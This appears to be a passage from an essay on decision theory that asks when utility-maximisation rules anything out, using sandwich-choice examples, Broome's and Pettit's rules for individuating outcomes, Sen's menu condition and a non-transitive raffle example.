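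One definition treats outcomes as complete courses of events. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Under this definition, the trip isn't evidence of incoherence, because the agent may value going round in a circle. AI Impacts, a research group, makes the same point about someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

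The other definition treats outcomes as snapshots of the world at an instant. Under this definition, the $150 trip is incoherent if the agent could have stayed where it was. Ngo objects that the definition also excludes reasonable goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The information needed to tell whether she has succeeded may not be in any snapshot, because the records of earlier years may be lost or false.

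Snapshots also never repeat exactly. The traveller returns to San Francisco older and with new memories, so even on the second definition the trip doesn't have to reveal an inconsistency. In practice we ignore such details, though no theorem determines which ones to ignore. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though she now remembers having refused.

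Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour and preferred the term "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the essay's overall argument. The problem he raised with snapshots also applies to the sandwich eater. Her state has to include her last sandwich, and we need a reason to include that but not the weather.

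### Short descriptions

Utility functions can be useful even if they rule nothing out, because they can describe preferences compactly. The points function doesn't do this, since we can't write it down without first writing down the whole rule. But the three numbers in the sandwich eater's penalty model cover every choice she could face in thirty lunches.

A short utility function can also make different predictions from a short rule. Suppose we have watched her eat PJPJ. Both the rule "start with peanut butter and then alternate" and the three numbers describe this well. Now suppose she has two lunches to plan and the second counts double. Under the rule, she still starts with peanut butter, but under the three numbers, she saves it for the second lunch if she plans ahead, as we saw earlier. We therefore learn something if a short utility function keeps predicting her choices in new circumstances.

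This defence replaces the claim that everyone maximises some utility function with the claim that a particular person maximises a simple one. The second claim could be false, and probably is false of some people. "Never break a promise" is a short rule, but a utility function over states of the world that led someone to keep every promise might take a very long description. The length of a description also depends on the language, so the defence works best when one description is far shorter than the others in any language we would think of using.

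### Caring only about how things end

Utility functions also rule out more if only the final state has value. Suppose that on Monday a woman signs up for one of two canteens. On Friday the north canteen will serve only peanut butter sandwiches and the south canteen only jam, and she cares only about Friday's sandwich. Suppose also that she chooses the north canteen when she comes to work by bus and the south canteen when she comes by train. Her first choice implies that peanut butter is at least as good as jam, and her second implies the reverse, so she must value the two equally.

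Longer problems work the same way. When only the ending matters, a state is worth as much as the best final state she can still reach from it. Suppose that, at the same point in time, she would pick A over B from one state and B over A from another. If both choices are optimal, A and B must be worth the same, and so must the final states she goes on to reach from them. If equalities like this link all the final states, her behaviour is optimal only if she values them all equally.

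This excludes the holder from the previous section, who always wants the kind of sandwich she isn't holding. At the last free swap, she trades whichever sandwich she has for the other kind, which is optimal only if she doesn't care which one she ends up with. The same goes for someone who always keeps what she has.

The restriction disappears if moments before the final state can also have value. The woman with two canteens might enjoy signing up for the north canteen on days when she comes by bus, and a large enough value for that moment would outweigh Friday's sandwich. The restriction also disappears if the final state records everything she has eaten. Different histories then never lead to the same state, so there are no equalities and all 32,768 rules pass again.

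The argument also assumes that nothing happens by chance and that she always knows which state she is in. Its main limitation is that it assumes she cares only about the ending, which someone has to establish separately. The sandwich eater cares about more than the ending, since she prefers PJP to PPP although both end with peanut butter. So does Ngo's author, with her thousand years of readers. The assumption is more plausible for someone saving for a house, or for a program trained only on final results.

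### Which differences may count

Philosophers raise the same problem about preference cycles. Suppose someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. As Thoma explains, we can remove the cycle by splitting a into "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c". If we can always do this, the requirement that preferences be transitive rules nothing out. And if we describe outcomes so finely that none occurs twice, nobody can reveal a cycle through their choices.

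The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on such splitting in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Under his rule, we may treat two outcomes as different only if it isn't irrational to prefer one to the other. He also describes getting the same result by allowing any distinction but adding "rational requirements of indifference". If rationality requires someone to be indifferent between the two versions of *a*, the cycle comes back.

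"Jam after peanut butter" and "jam after jam" pass Broome's test. A taste becomes less pleasant with repetition, and few people would call it irrational to prefer a jam sandwich after a peanut butter one to a jam sandwich after another jam one. The sandwich eater's utility may therefore depend on what she ate last.

The holder probably fails the test. When she has peanut butter, she would rather swap it for jam than keep it, and when she has jam, she would rather swap it for peanut butter. These preferences are consistent if getting a sandwich by swapping and keeping one of the same kind are different outcomes. But if rationality requires her to be indifferent between those two, she prefers jam to peanut butter and peanut butter to jam, which is a contradiction.

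Broome's rule would also limit how past sandwiches can affect preferences. Suppose someone wants jam only when she has eaten an odd number of peanut butter sandwiches in her life. A utility function over sequences can represent this preference. But it is hard to think of a reason for it, and without one Broome would not let us distinguish jam after 400 peanut butter sandwiches from jam after 401. His rule would let older lunches matter if there were a reason for them to, while the last-sandwich model excludes them by assumption.

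The obvious difficulty is that we have to know which preferences are rational before we can apply Broome's rule. Suppose a woman refuses to eat jam two days running because her family thinks it brings bad luck. If her preference is irrational, the rule merges the two jam outcomes, and her preferences come out contradictory. That seems wrong, because her preferences are consistent and her mistake is a false belief about luck.

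Many decision theorists also think that rationality requires only consistency and leaves people free to want anything. Broome argues that this position is unstable, because consistency alone excludes nothing until we say which outcomes count as the same. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends the position against him. According to the paper, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the person, so it does not address whether that description is legitimate. This answers Broome's objection, but someone still has to decide how to describe the sandwiches.

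Thoma sets out two rules that rely on the person's own attitudes instead. James Dreier's rule treats two outcomes as different if the person actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. This amounts to the same rule as James Joyce's in the first section. Dreier's rule allows the preferences of the woman who fears bad luck, but it also allows those of the holder and the woman who counts her sandwiches.

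Philip Pettit distinguishes outcomes if they differ in some quality that the person cares about, where caring can't just mean preferring one to the other. His rule seems the most useful of the three for the sandwich eater, because we can look for evidence other than her choices of what she cares about. In the experiments by Barbara Rolls and her colleagues, people rated a food as less pleasant after eating it, before anyone offered them a second course. If the sandwich eater's ratings fall too, we have a reason to distinguish the two jam sandwiches that doesn't depend on the reversal we are trying to explain. If the holder's ratings of an uneaten sandwich don't change when she picks it up, we have no such reason, although she may still care about something else.

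### Choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar problem about menus. His condition α requires that if someone chooses an option from a large menu, it is also acceptable to her from any smaller menu that contains it. The cake eater from the first section, who takes the medium slice only when there is a larger one, violates this condition. If he doesn't want to be the person who took the biggest slice, we can describe the outcomes as "a medium slice, with a larger one left" and "a medium slice, the largest available". His choices are then consistent, just as the sandwich eater's are when we describe the outcomes as sequences.

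*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies people who also care about what they would have got had they chosen differently. An observer who records only what they actually get may find violations of α and even preference cycles. For example, suppose each of three raffles pays one of three prizes with equal chances:

- Raffle A pays £2, £4 or £9.
- Raffle B pays £1, £6 or £8.
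- Raffle C pays £3, £5 or £7.

Suppose a man choosing between two raffles wants only to win more than the other one would have paid, so his utility is 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. He is offered pairs from three raffles, A, B and C, whose draws are independent. A pays more than B with probability 5/9, B pays more than C with probability 5/9, and C pays more than A with probability 5/9. He therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, although he maximises the expectation of a simple utility function.

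In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine how well such redescriptions work, with Sen's examples among their main cases. Schwarz reports that they consider it "utterly unpractical" to model regret by enriching the outcomes. He allows that they may be right for some applications, where it may be easier to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule for choosing. He prefers to keep the ordinary expected-utility rule and restrict the utility function. For the sandwich eater, one such restriction is that the utility of each lunch may depend only on that lunch and the one before it.
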